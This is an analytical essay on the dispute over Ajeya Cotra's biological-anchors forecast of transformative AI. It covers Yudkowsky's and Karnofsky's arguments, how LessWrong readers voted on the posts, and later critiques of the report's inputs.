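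Yudkowsky regards the 2020 report as another attempt of the same type, with network parameters in place of operations and training runs in place of evolution. His most specific objection concerns algorithmic progress. If the computing requirement halves every two to three years, he argues, then AI methods became only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone using 2006 methods should then be able to reproduce any 2021 result with about 50 times the computing power, and to reach a professional standard at the board game Go with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players. He finds this unbelievable because deep networks did not work in 2006. He leaves his opponents' answer blank at this point in the dialogue, and Karnofsky did not address the objection in his reply.

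The objection also applies to Cotra's main evidence on algorithms. Hernandez and Brown measured progress on something an older network, AlexNet, could already do, so their comparison cannot capture an advance that makes an impossible task possible. How much this matters depends on whether the methods of 2020 could produce transformative AI, given enough computation. If they could, a rate measured on tasks that were already possible is a fair starting point, but otherwise R has no finite value and there is no figure for algorithmic progress to reduce. Cotra allowed for something close to this second case by giving a 10 per cent probability to requirements above every anchor. Yudkowsky thought it much more likely.

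### Always thirty years ahead

When the imaginary OpenPhil gives its median as 2050, Yudkowsky cites a rule he credits to the writer Charles Platt, that people always forecast strong AI about thirty years from when they are writing. Yudkowsky thinks thirty years simply sounds reasonable to would-be forecasters. He suggests sarcastically that uncertain inputs, such as the algorithmic halving time, helped Cotra's model arrive at exactly that figure.

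| Forecaster | Year made | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | 22 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | within 30 years | up to 30 |
| Yudkowsky, aged 19 | 1999 | 2020 | 21 |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | 2023, for the hardware | 22 |
| Unnamed, from evolution | about 2006 | none | none |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |

The forecasts fit the thirty-year rule poorly. Apart from Cotra's, which is the one in dispute, only Vinge's is thirty years ahead. Yudkowsky conjectures that Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician, chose thirty as a deliberate reference to Platt, whom Vinge cites in the same speech. Yudkowsky prefers the range Vinge gave elsewhere in the speech, 2005 to 2030, which is 12 to 37 years ahead. The three dated biological forecasts before Cotra's (Yudkowsky counts his own among them) are all 21 or 22 years ahead, which suggests a rule of about twenty years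 instead.

Yudkowsky doesn't explain how he chose his cases. They are forecasts he read when young, argued about or made himself, and he didn't look systematically for people who had predicted five years or a hundred. His cases can therefore illustrate a pattern without showing how common it is. Karnofsky pointed to a larger collection of past forecasts and thought its trend would put a forecast made in 2020 more than thirty years ahead. A commenter who fitted a line to the data agreed. After dropping every prediction later than 2100, which the commenter admitted was arbitrary, they found a tolerable fit to Platt's rule and a median of 25 years.

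The record of failure is also thinner than "never works" suggests. When Yudkowsky published the essay in December 2021, only two of the dates in the table had passed, Moravec's and his own. The estimate from evolution gave no date. Judging methods this way is also a problem in general, because until AGI exists, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, however carefully it was made, and no open forecast can count in a method's favour. Both failed forecasts gave dates that were too early, so they do not support the view that 2050 is too late.

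If a method gives thirty years whenever anybody uses it, its answer contains no information. Cotra's model does not keep the date at a fixed distance, because the date is the point where two trends cross. A forecaster who had entered the same trends and the same requirement in 2010 would also have got about 2050, which was then forty years away. Yudkowsky anticipates this defence and replies that people can always find, in hindsight, a trend that events have followed. He has a point, since a forecaster in 2010 was unlikely to choose Cotra's inputs. The charge is therefore stronger as a criticism of how she chose them.

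Cotra had room to choose a date that sounded reasonable. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her median as 2040 with her aggressive inputs and 2090 with her conservative ones, so she could have published any figure from 20 to 70 years ahead without leaving the range she took seriously. Yudkowsky shows that a preference for 30 years could have influenced her choice, but he gives no direct evidence that it did. Karnofsky replied that his median was 40 years away, and that several people he knew had medians of 15 years or less based on their own interpretations of the same analysis.

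Karnofsky also saw no disgrace in being compared with Moravec. Most people in 1988 would have said that human-level AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. Karnofsky thought Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 would look impressive beside that attitude if transformative AI arrived around 2060, as he then expected. The forecast would look better still if transformative AI arrived between 2025 and 2040, where he thought Yudkowsky's own median lay. More generally, he argued that "a few decades" had been a good answer for the past few decades.

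This reply weakens the argument from guilt by association. But it relies on a disputed arrival date, and it compares Moravec with people who mostly gave no number. Moravec could also have come fairly close for poor reasons. Karnofsky said that in 1990 he would not have rejected Moravec's framework, but would have given a somewhat later date out of general caution. That supports Yudkowsky's view that a sensible reader at the time could not have seen what the calculation was missing.

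### Little information, or a late date

For much of the dialogue, Yudkowsky calls Cotra's estimate both worthless and predictably too high. The imaginary OpenPhil objects that he has to choose. If the estimate is predictably too high, it is informative as at least a rough upper limit. If it doesn't even provide that, he has no grounds for saying which way it errs.

Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice" in this and revises his position. He now says that the method, on its own terms, would tell us very little about when AGI will arrive, and adds that his own model happens to give earlier dates than Cotra's. The revision is an improvement, because the uselessness of a method is no evidence about the direction of its error. If Cotra's calculation has no connection with the true date, its result of 2050 is no more informative than a year drawn out of a hat. It gives no reason to prefer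 2030 to 2120, so anyone who thinks 2050 is too late needs other evidence.

Most of Yudkowsky's other evidence is about knowledge. He argues that people rarely forget how to do things, so the cheapest known way to build a mind should keep getting cheaper. He adds that researchers actively look for shortcuts, and that anybody who builds AGI in 2040 will probably use a route that nobody could have described in 2020. His example of a possible shortcut is mixture-of-experts, in which researchers train smaller networks and combine them, though he says he does not particularly expect it to succeed.

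But Cotra had already assumed that the requirement would fall. To show that her date is too late, Yudkowsky has to establish that advances in knowledge will reduce the requirement faster than she assumed, and by his own account nobody can graph the growth of knowledge. He acknowledges part of this difficulty, saying that he can predict that there will be another major change in methods much better than he can predict when it will come.

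One of Yudkowsky's arguments points towards a later date. He doubted that the type of model Cotra had in mind could reach human intelligence. He mostly suspected that a GPT architecture scaled up to the size of a human brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3's performance. AGI would then have to wait for a different approach. Whether this delay would outweigh the shortcuts depends on how soon researchers found a better approach, and he gave no estimate of that.

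Yudkowsky offers a compromise to readers who insist on using biology, which is to imagine a range from the computation of all evolution down to that of a single brain. In 1960, when researchers knew very little about minds, the way to get AGI from a limitless computer with the least computation might have been to re-run evolution. Gradient descent has since moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude towards the brain's end of the range, and further discoveries should move it further, which is a reason to expect Cotra's requirement to prove too high. Yudkowsky presents this as a way for people to make mostly the same errors and get a slightly better answer, and he warns against extrapolating the movement to a date.

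Yudkowsky would not give a median, because he considers naming particular years harmful to clear thinking, but he conceded that he acted like someone whose median was well before 2050. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander mentions that Yudkowsky had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Yudkowsky's claim about the date is therefore hard to compare with Cotra's, which gives a probability for every year.

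Yudkowsky also argues that doubts about his own model don't by themselves justify adopting Open Philanthropy's median of 2050. Another character in the dialogue, Humbali, thinks that Yudkowsky should move towards that estimate to the extent that he might be wrong, because a wider spread of dates is more modest. Yudkowsky replies that a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years away has an extremely wide spread, but is also about 99 per cent sure that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, so a wider spread isn't always more modest. He says explicitly that Open Philanthropy had not made Humbali's argument.

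Karnofsky largely agreed with Yudkowsky on this point. He wrote that the report gave people who expected AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biological anchors no positive reason to change their minds. He valued it mainly as a way to persuade people who started out assuming that AGI was a very long way off.

### Bounding and pinpointing

Yudkowsky insisted that the makers of AGI would not train a brain-sized network with the methods of 2020. Karnofsky agreed, and considered it unlikely that anybody would build transformative AI through the single enormous training run that Cotra's model describes. He expected more gradual progress, in which narrow systems earned money, attracted investment and became broader. But he objected that Yudkowsky had presented Cotra as assuming the opposite. In a passage Karnofsky quoted, she argued that by the time one particular route became affordable, somebody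 might plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one.

If Cotra's brute-force route would work, and the cost of computation is the only obstacle, then transformative AI will arrive no later than the year that route becomes affordable. The probability of transformative AI by any given year is therefore at least as high as the model's estimate, and the median arrival year is no later than 2052. Karnofsky calls this use of the report bounding, because it limits when something could plausibly happen, and contrasts it with pinpointing, which means naming the most likely date.

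In his own conclusions, for example, Karnofsky gave each of three years a probability and a range outside which he would find another person's view hard to understand.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

These figures involve considerable judgement. He wrote that he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which he would normally translate into a probability of 60 to 65 per cent. He lowered it to 50 per cent because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof.

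Yudkowsky objected that the brute-force method may not work, in which case its requirements can't set an upper limit on what AGI requires. Karnofsky thought that something not far from the GPT design, though not necessarily that exact design, was a strong contender, especially with decades of further research. He called that assumption tentative but probably true, whereas Yudkowsky had called it tentative and probably false. Karnofsky also saw no strong reason to expect a new approach to dominate by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs. This disagreement is more useful than the one about Platt's rule because people can test it by building larger models.

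In Yudkowsky's scene set in 1988, Humbali treats Moravec's biological estimate as a pair of rough limits. AGI is unlikely to exist yet when supercomputers run at 10⁷ operations a second, and will probably exist by the time they reach 10¹⁹. In a footnote, Yudkowsky equates the higher figure with ten of the large clusters of AI chips that Google was using in 2021. People therefore had a million times the brain's estimated speed available, and AGI had not arrived. The example has limited weight, since Yudkowsky invented Humbali and his limits after the fact, but it shows that a bound with an enormous margin can still fail if the estimate omits a requirement. The omitted requirement here was training, which Cotra included, though she could not be sure that she had included everything else.

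Cotra presented her median as a central estimate, not only as a bound. In another passage that Karnofsky quotes, she considers the argument that cheaper routes make her probabilities too low. She weighs it against influences that make them too high, and decides that the most reasonable reading is "a rough central estimate" of when transformative AI will be developed. In the interview with Filan, she similarly said that researchers might get there sooner by combining specialised models or programming some abilities directly, and later if they lacked suitable data and training environments. These are reasons to treat 2050 as a middle value that could be wrong in either direction. Karnofsky used similar language in his own summary, calling the method the best available for a "best guess estimate" of transformative AI timelines.

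Cotra's method also suits a central estimate better than an upper limit. To set an upper limit, a forecaster would choose an amount of computation that is very likely to be enough and ask when somebody could afford it. Cotra instead weighted her anchors by plausibility, and even moved some probability away from the lowest requirements. The evolution anchor is the closest the report comes to a deliberately high requirement. Karnofsky calls it very conservative and notes that on its own it gives about a 50 per cent chance by 2100. A reader who wants only a cautious bound could use that figure, but it is much less informative than a median of about 2050.

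Karnofsky was entitled to use the report to set bounds on AI timelines, and he corrected Yudkowsky's account of what Cotra assumed about methods. But he didn't withdraw her median estimate, and it is fair to judge Cotra by that figure because she published it as her best guess.

An upper limit on cost can also show that transformative AI is unlikely to arrive after a certain date, but not that it is unlikely to arrive earlier, because somebody may find a cheaper way to build it at any point. Karnofsky therefore needs another argument for his upper figure of 50 per cent for 2036. He wrote that most of his case against shorter timelines would rest on the lack of strong arguments for them and on the burden of proof. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, the limit would have held, but Cotra's median would have been about twenty years too late.

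For Open Philanthropy, the probability of early arrival mattered more than the median. Cotra told Filan that the most important question for its decisions was whether transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was plausible, with a probability in the tens of per cent. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that the chance within 20 years was at least 10 per cent, and the foundation had been acting on that estimate since. Cotra's report seemed to confirm it. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* records that her best guess for 2036 was 18 per cent and that her aggressive inputs gave 45 per cent. Her conservative inputs gave 2 per cent, so the report's support for Karnofsky's estimate depended on her choice of inputs.

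## How readers voted and whom they deferred to

Yudkowsky's essay and Karnofsky's reply have almost the same karma on LessWrong. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* had 157 points on 17 February 2025. The reply had 149 points on 8 June 2025, according to the list of December 2021 posts on GreaterWrong, another website for reading LessWrong. By August 2026, the reply had 155.

Cotra's report probably has at least 135 karma points. In GreaterWrong's May 2025 ranking of 2020 posts by karma, the posts in places 101 to 150 had between 135 and 111 points, and the report was not among them. It could have scored below 111, but that would be surprising for a post that did so well in the annual Review.

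| Text | Posted | Karma | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's report, LessWrong | 18 September 2020 | probably 135 or more | 25 May 2025 |
| Cotra's report, Effective Altruism Forum | 15 December 2020 | 35 | 14 August 2026 |
| Yudkowsky's essay | 1 December 2021 | 157 | 17 February 2025 |
| Karnofsky's reply | 23 December 2021 | 149 | 8 June 2025 |
| Karnofsky's reply | 23 December 2021 | 155 | 14 August 2026 |

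All of these totals were recorded years after the argument, so they include votes from people who already knew how AI had developed since. The reply gained six points in 14 months, which suggests that late votes arrive slowly, at least for that post. But the totals don't show how the texts scored in early 2022, when the dispute was fresh. The gap between the essay and the reply is also too small to mean much, since a few votes from high-karma users could close it.

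The two scores for Cotra's report show how much karma depends on where and when a post appears. The Effective Altruism Forum's copy went up three months after the original and has only 35 points, even though many of the forum's users had good reason to care about the subject. On LessWrong, a moderator curated Yudkowsky's essay and, a few weeks later, Karnofsky's reply. Curation gave both posts extra publicity, which may partly explain why their scores are so close.

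Neither score is especially high for the site. The essay and the reply both fell outside the top hundred posts on GreaterWrong's ranking for 2021, where the hundredth post had 162 points. Five days after Karnofsky's reply, another user posted *A non-magical explanation of Jeffrey Epstein*, which had 329 points by June 2025, more than twice the score of either. This suggests that scores are a poor guide to how good each side's case about AI timelines was.

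The essay drew far more comments than the reply, 142 to 46. It is also much longer, with an estimated reading time of 65 minutes to the reply's 15, and it makes more claims that readers might dispute. Comments show that a post interested people, but the commenters may have disagreed with it.

Links are a better measure of how much people used the report. By August 2026, the page for *Draft report on AI timelines* listed more than 150 links from posts and comments on the two forums, though some were copies of the same text. The links dated from October 2020 to July 2026. Both critics and admirers linked to the report, and Karnofsky's reply is on the list. The links show that people who wrote about timelines kept returning to Cotra's work for almost six years, whether or not they agreed with its median.

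A post's karma also combines votes cast for different reasons. Readers may vote for a post because they think it is true, find it useful, or want more people to see it. Moderators were testing a system that let readers score comments on two dimensions, and they turned it on for the discussion of Karnofsky's reply, but posts still had a single score.

### The vote on posts from 2020

LessWrong's annual Review gives better evidence than karma, because voters compare posts long after publication and have a limited number of points to allocate. The organisers announced the 2020 Review about two hours after Yudkowsky published his essay, according to a listing on the page for *Covid Christmas* (2021). So his criticism was available from the start of the Review, not only during the final vote.

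According to LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, users nominated 400 posts, and 121 of them received at least one written review and went on to the final vote. (A 122nd was missing from the published table, apparently because of a time zone bug on the site.) In the final vote, 211 users cast 2,877 votes, or about 14 each. Posts averaged only 24 votes, so a few enthusiasts could greatly affect a post's rank.

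Cotra's report came first or second on three of the four versions of the ranking that the organisers examined.

| Whose votes | First place | Cotra's report |
|---|---|---|
| Users with at least 1,000 karma | Cotra's report | first, in a close group of four |
| Alignment Forum users | Cotra's report | first, by a very substantial margin |
| All users | microCOVID.org | in the top ten |
| All users, with those above 1,000 karma counted three times | microCOVID.org | second |

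MicroCOVID.org, a website for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19 from everyday activities, won the vote of all users by a wide margin. Apart from first place, the top ten was nearly the same whichever votes the organisers counted. One commenter thought the different winners made sense, because long-standing users could be expected to favour technical posts on AI alignment more than the wider community did. When the same commenter counted the votes of high-karma users twice instead of three times, microCOVID.org still came first.

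Whether the report won therefore depends on whose votes are counted. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in LessWrong's first Review, and under that rule Cotra would have won outright. More people could vote in the 2020 Review, but the main results table still showed only the votes of high-karma users. Anyone who missed the note above the table could easily have thought that the whole site had ranked the report first. At least one reader did miss the note, and complained that the organisers seemed to be ignoring everyone else's votes.

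The Alignment Forum vote is the closest thing here to a judgement by specialists, since many of the forum's members knew enough about machine learning to check Cotra's assumptions. They were also unusually likely to need a timeline for their own work, and the report was important to them even if its central estimate was wrong, because it could affect Open Philanthropy's grants.

The result is still good evidence that Yudkowsky's essay did not destroy the report's standing. Enough experienced users disagreed with him, or valued the report anyway, to rank it first. His essay may have lost the report some votes, but there was no earlier vote to show how many.

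The vote is much weaker evidence about the 2050 date, because the organisers had asked users to vote for posts that made "a significant intellectual contribution", and a post could do that even if its date was wrong. That criterion was also open to interpretation. Several people asked whether the Review was supposed to reward microCOVID.org, which was plainly useful but might not count as intellectual progress. The organiser defended it, arguing partly that its method of dividing risk into units that people can add up was a lasting idea. Voters could similarly have valued Cotra's report for dividing a forecast into parts that people can discuss separately, without believing the numbers she put in.

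Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was the commenter who praised the report but thought its compute estimate was too high. LessWrong reprinted his review when it announced the Review's prizes on 20 February 2022. Any vote he cast for the report also, in effect, supported an earlier date than Cotra's.

The moderators had $10,000 to award based on the vote, and gave some writers top prizes of $1,000 and others honourable mentions of $500. They wanted to reward posts that did well on the four versions of the ranking, so Cotra very probably received a top prize. One organiser had earlier suggested giving extra money to both Cotra's report and microCOVID.org, because each had won a different vote.

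Readers could also donate money to thank particular writers. Twelve readers gave a total of $1,770, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, matched it. One donor chose Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, which bears directly on Cotra's definition of transformative AI in terms of economic growth. With so few donors, this choice shows little beyond what one reader valued.

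The prize announcement said Cotra's report had "inspired a ton of discussion". The organiser planned to include it in a collection of the best posts of 2020, along with Yudkowsky's essay and Karnofsky's reply, which he called contextual reviews. He evidently saw the argument that followed the report as part of its value. On that view, a strong criticism could add to the report's reputation by giving readers another reason to study it.

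### The vote on posts from 2021

LessWrong users voted on Yudkowsky's essay a year later, in the 2021 Review, and ranked it 94th out of 149 posts. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* lists it as number 93 because the numbering starts from zero. Users had nominated 452 posts, of which 149 received a review, and 238 people voted.

Voters in LessWrong's 2021 Review probably voted when ChatGPT was already in use. LessWrong opened its Reviews for 2019, 2020 and 2022 in the first week of December of the following year, and the 2020 Review took two months. If the 2021 Review kept to the same calendar, it opened within days of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and closed in early 2023. Voters could then take some account of the sudden public interest in language models, but they voted before most of the evidence about either side's expectations appeared.

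Karnofsky's reply is not on the list. Posts needed at least one review to reach the final vote, and the reply still had none in June 2025. Users therefore never chose between the essay and the reply in a Review. They never chose between the essay and Cotra's report either, because the report belonged to the previous year.

The report's first place and the essay's 94th are not directly comparable, because they competed against different posts for the votes of somewhat different groups of people. The essay's place also doesn't show how many people disliked it, since a post can finish low either because many voters scored it negatively or because most gave it no score. The second explanation is plausible for a 65-minute dialogue, because voters who hadn't finished it might reasonably have chosen not to score it.

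Voters who valued Yudkowsky's views on AI had several of his posts to choose from, and they preferred others to the one about biological anchors. *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, a conversation with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo about whether people can make advanced AI safe, came 10th. His conversation with Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI will transform the world came 49th. Dislike of Yudkowsky himself is therefore a poor explanation for how the biological-anchors post ranked.

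They also ranked Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* 8th ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), a post that used Cotra's framework but disagreed with her date. He asked readers to imagine that researchers in 2020 had a trillion times as much computation, and described what they might build with it. If those systems would probably be transformative, a forecaster should put most of the probability for the training requirement below that amount, and more of it in the range that companies will reach soon, which gives earlier dates than Cotra's.

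Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* came 74th, 20 places above Yudkowsky's essay. It argues that the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are not good reasons to dismiss comparisons between brains and AI. Kokotajlo wrote it in January 2021, before Yudkowsky's essay, but it defends the kind of comparison that Yudkowsky attacked.

These places suggest that many voters liked the biological-anchors framework and were also open to earlier dates. That would explain why they gave Cotra and Kokotajlo more support than Yudkowsky's essay, even though Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky agreed that 2050 was too late. The evidence for this is modest, since people had many reasons to vote for an entertaining thought experiment, and the ranking doesn't show whether the same users supported both Cotra and Kokotajlo.

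Karma would have predicted some of this but missed much of it. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* had 228 points in May 2025, more than the essay's 157. But the post about Jeffrey Epstein, with 329, came 131st in the Review, well below the essay. Readers seem to have used the two systems differently, and a year's delay gave them time to notice which posts they still thought about.

LessWrong gives each year's posts only one Review. Users ranked Cotra's post first in February 2022, before she revised her forecast, and ranked Yudkowsky's 94th about a year later. They could not rank either post again after the rapid progress of the following years, so the results reflect only what users thought at the time.

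### Whom readers deferred to

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered a survey about which people or sources they deferred to on AI timelines most, second-most and third-most. Deferring to someone means giving their opinion some weight, so the survey was closer to a measure of belief than the Review was.

Respondents most often named Cotra and themselves, meaning their own independent impression of the evidence. Each of these answers appeared at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each appearing roughly twice as often as anyone further down.

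The organisers also tried weighting the choices instead of counting them equally, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The order changed a little, but Cotra and the respondents' own views remained clearly ahead.

One commenter had expected respondents to turn more to the forecasting site Metaculus and to surveys of AI researchers. The commenter was pleased that they hadn't, partly because many researchers had answered those surveys inconsistently, and because there was little reason to think that expertise in building AI made someone good at predicting it. Another commenter pointed out that Epoch, in its own comparison of timelines, had given less weight to Cotra than the respondents did, and more to Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety.

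The survey has weaknesses as a measure of opinion. Anyone who saw the announcement could respond, so the 91 people may have differed from other users and almost certainly differed from AI researchers in general. The questions didn't cover how much weight people gave each choice, so somebody who took 90 per cent of their view from Cotra and somebody who took 40 per cent could give the same answer.

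Independent judgement is also hard to separate from deference. A respondent who had read Cotra's report, changed two of its inputs and adopted the result might call this their own view or deference to her. One commenter suspected that people liked to think their views were independent, and suggested that the results showed whom they *claimed* to defer to. If so, the survey may understate Cotra's influence, since some people who named themselves could have formed their opinions with her model.

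Cotra published a revised median of 2040 for transformative AI in August 2022, two months before the survey, so deferring to her no longer meant expecting it around 2050. Some respondents may have had the old date in mind and others the new one, and the survey didn't record which. The result shows that people trusted her judgement, and they may have trusted it more because she had changed her mind in public, but it doesn't show what the 91 people thought of the 2020 estimate.

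Respondents could also name the biological-anchors report separately from its author. Because some of the answers overlapped, the organisers put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the report into a single Open Philanthropy group in one version of the results. This is sensible, because Karnofsky relied heavily on Cotra's method and Cotra had relied on Christiano's judgement, so their three forecasts were far from independent.

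## What reviewers wrote between 2020 and 2022

Votes and surveys show that many readers valued Cotra's report, and some explained why in written reviews. Kokotajlo wrote the most enthusiastic one, although he thought the date she forecast was too late. In his review under *Draft report on AI timelines*, he compared her framework to the climate models that scientists use to forecast warming. He considered it much better than extending a graph of past AI performance, listing factors that might help or hinder progress, or polling "people with vaguely related credentials". He thought all discussion of AI timelines should begin with her framework.

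Kokotajlo argued that Cotra's framework itself assumes very little. Someone who thinks a shortage of data will hold AI back, for example, can still use it by giving most of the probability to very high training requirements and replacing Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with a rate at which data collection improves. He therefore thought it was a mistake to average a date from her model with one based on the growth of the world economy, and that forecasters should instead put everything they know into some version of her model.

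The comparison with climate models is too generous, because scientists can check a climate model against past temperatures, but nobody can check an estimate of the training requirement until transformative AI exists. The framework also accommodates almost any opinion, so it gives no reason to prefer 2050 to 2035 until somebody supplies the inputs. Kokotajlo told another commenter that he set the six anchors aside and entered his own distribution for the requirement, with the anchors as one influence on it. Few readers were likely to do this, and Jacob Cannell, commenting on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, thought most people would just look at the default median.

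### A trillion times more computation

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, had already used the framework to get earlier dates. In his thought experiment, a "Compute Fairy" grants a trillionfold speed-up in 2016, and over the next five years DeepMind and OpenAI train their best-known systems with about 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³. Whether anyone in this scenario would build transformative AI depends on whether the methods of 2020 would be enough with far more computation, a central disagreement about timelines.

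Kokotajlo thought 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough, and in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he gave Cotra's probability as 50 per cent. If a reader raises that figure to 80 per cent and keeps the relative probabilities of the smaller requirements the same, each of those probabilities grows by a factor of 1.6. Cotra's 10 per cent for 2031 then becomes 16 per cent, her 18 per cent for 2036 becomes about 29 per cent, and her median moves from 2052 to roughly 2042. Kokotajlo also suspected that better methods would reduce the requirement faster than Cotra projected, which would make the median earlier still.

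One commenter objected that a sceptic might put all the extra probability just below 10³⁵ FLOP, because Kokotajlo's imaginary systems use about that much. The near-term probabilities would then hardly change. But someone who learns only that the requirement is probably below 10³⁵ FLOP has no reason to favour values just below it, so spreading the extra probability in proportion to their earlier beliefs is the better default.

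Another reader complained that the post made the imaginary systems sound impressive without explaining what they could do. Kokotajlo admitted that he had spent little of the post arguing that they would be transformative. He had argued this by extending the scaling trends of the time to much larger systems, and he accepted that those trends might level off. The thought experiment is therefore a good way to find out what someone believes about scaling, but it gives a sceptic little reason to change their mind.

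### Whether the anchors should agree

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, objected to Cotra taking a weighted average of her anchors' distributions. He thought this discarded information, because in principle the anchors all measure the same thing, the computation needed for transformative AI.

One anchor might put the requirement at 10³¹ FLOP and another at 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Averaging them with equal weights gives a distribution with two peaks and a probability of about 25 per cent that the requirement is below 10³¹. If both anchors are independent measurements of one quantity, the Bayesian method is to multiply the two curves and rescale the result. This gives a single peak at about 3 × 10³⁴ and a probability of less than 1 per cent that the requirement is below 10³¹. Roodman acknowledged that the result can look odd, since the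 new centre may be a value that was unlikely under either anchor.

He wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way of reconciling the anchors rather than apply this rule mechanically, and he suggested a single framework with two levels of training. On the lower level, a network adjusts its parameters, much as an animal learns during its life. On the upper level, researchers try different designs, much as evolution does, and each complete training run counts as one step in this search.

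Several commenters defended Cotra's averaging when the review became public. They read her anchors as rival hypotheses about the first transformative model. That model can't have a horizon of both seconds and years, they argued, so multiplying those two distributions makes no sense. This answer is convincing for the three neural-network anchors but less so for the lifetime and evolution anchors. A person learns with a brain that evolution produced, and Roodman's two levels describe that relationship better than a choice between the two anchors does.

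Another commenter suggested using the earliest route's date when any one of several routes would be enough. If two independent routes each have a 50 per cent chance of becoming affordable by 2050, the chance that at least one does is 75 per cent, whereas averaging the two gives 50 per cent. The commenter's method would make Cotra's forecast earlier. Roodman's own objection does not clearly favour an earlier or a later date, but his multiplication rule, taken literally, would considerably narrow the range of dates in her forecast.

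### Hardware and missing architectures

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thought Cotra's result depended on decades of further hardware progress and on a poorly supported estimate of algorithmic progress. Her model gives a 78 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100 if computing prices fall as she projected. If a dollar eventually buys only about 860 times as much computation as it did in 2020, the chance is 52 per cent. If computers never improve, it is still 34 per cent, which nostalgebraist found astonishing.

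A rough calculation shows where the 34 per cent comes from. On Cotra's growth assumption, 1 per cent of US output in 2100 would be about $2.2 trillion, which would buy 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 prices. After the maximum algorithmic gain, the short-horizon network needs about 10²⁹ FLOP, so the 34 per cent includes the lifetime anchor, more than half of the short-horizon anchor and parts of two others. The figure follows from the inputs, but it depends on somebody paying $2.2 trillion for one training run on 80-year-old technology, so nostalgebraist had reason to be surprised.

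The writer Dan Luu repeated the criticism in an essay on futurists' predictions but misquoted its figures. He attached the 34 per cent to a 144-fold improvement in hardware, so a further sixfold improvement seemed to add 18 percentage points. Paul Christiano, who disclosed that he was married to Cotra and might be biased, pointed out that those 18 points came from an improvement of about three orders of magnitude. Luu corrected his essay. On the correct figures, each extra order of magnitude adds about six points, which is to be expected from a model that spreads its probability over some 20 orders of magnitude.

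Christiano also argued that doubts about hardware in the late twenty-first century matter little for the next 10 or 20 years. He thought a better criticism was that people could simply look at current AI systems and judge that they were close to transformative, and that the next most plausible was that people could judge that they were not.

Jennifer Lin's *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022), which won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, challenged the assumption that enough computation would be sufficient to produce AGI. Lin gave reasons why the AI architectures of 2022 might never scale to AGI. She also argued that researchers don't know how to define a set of possible architectures that is small enough to search and includes one that would work. If they can't, using as much computation as evolution did would not guarantee AGI, so the evolution anchor would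 not limit how late AGI could arrive.

Part of Lin's argument concerned the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough network of a simple type can imitate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The theorem does not show that training will find the right settings, so Lin argued that it was not evidence that deep learning would produce transformative AI. When a commenter pressed her, she agreed that she had no firm argument that more complicated networks would fail, only a sketch of how somebody might construct such an argument.

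A commenter on Lin's review attributed the dispute to different starting intuitions. The commenter read Lin as giving about a 50 per cent chance that the brain uses a special architecture that researchers couldn't find even with evolution's computation. Cotra gave it 10 per cent, and the commenter thought even 5 per cent was generous. Changing only Cotra's 10 per cent to 50 would reduce the model's probability of transformative AI by 2050 from 47 to 26 per cent. The probability would reach only 43 per cent by 2100, so there would be no median date this century. Lin and Yudkowsky both doubted that existing architectures would scale to AGI. The calculation shows how much later the dates become for someone who has that doubt and does not expect a shortcut.

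Critics also questioned whether Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP was enough to re-run evolution, since her figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2024) collects several replacement estimates. Nuño Sempere's estimate for the environment adds a negligible 10²⁹ FLOP or so. Ege Erdil's estimate for simulating the whole Earth raises the total to 10⁴⁵ FLOP, and a molecular simulation raises it to 10⁶⁰.

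Erdil also pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet where evolution did produce intelligence. If evolution usually fails to do so, a search that reliably succeeds might need up to a million times more computation than an estimate based on Earth's history. Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10 per cent of the weight, so these corrections barely change her median. They matter more for Karnofsky, who used the anchor as a very conservative estimate.

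### Hobbhahn's inputs

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn kept Cotra's model and changed its inputs. He said he had collected all his disagreements before seeing what date they implied, and would have argued for a later date if they had implied one.

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves through better algorithms every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
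| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Model's computation compared with the brain's | 10 times as much | about a third |
| Combined weight of genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% |
| Year by which the probability is 10% | about 2032 | about 2025 |
| Median | about 2052 | about 2036 |
| Year by which the probability is 75% | about 2085 | about 2052 |

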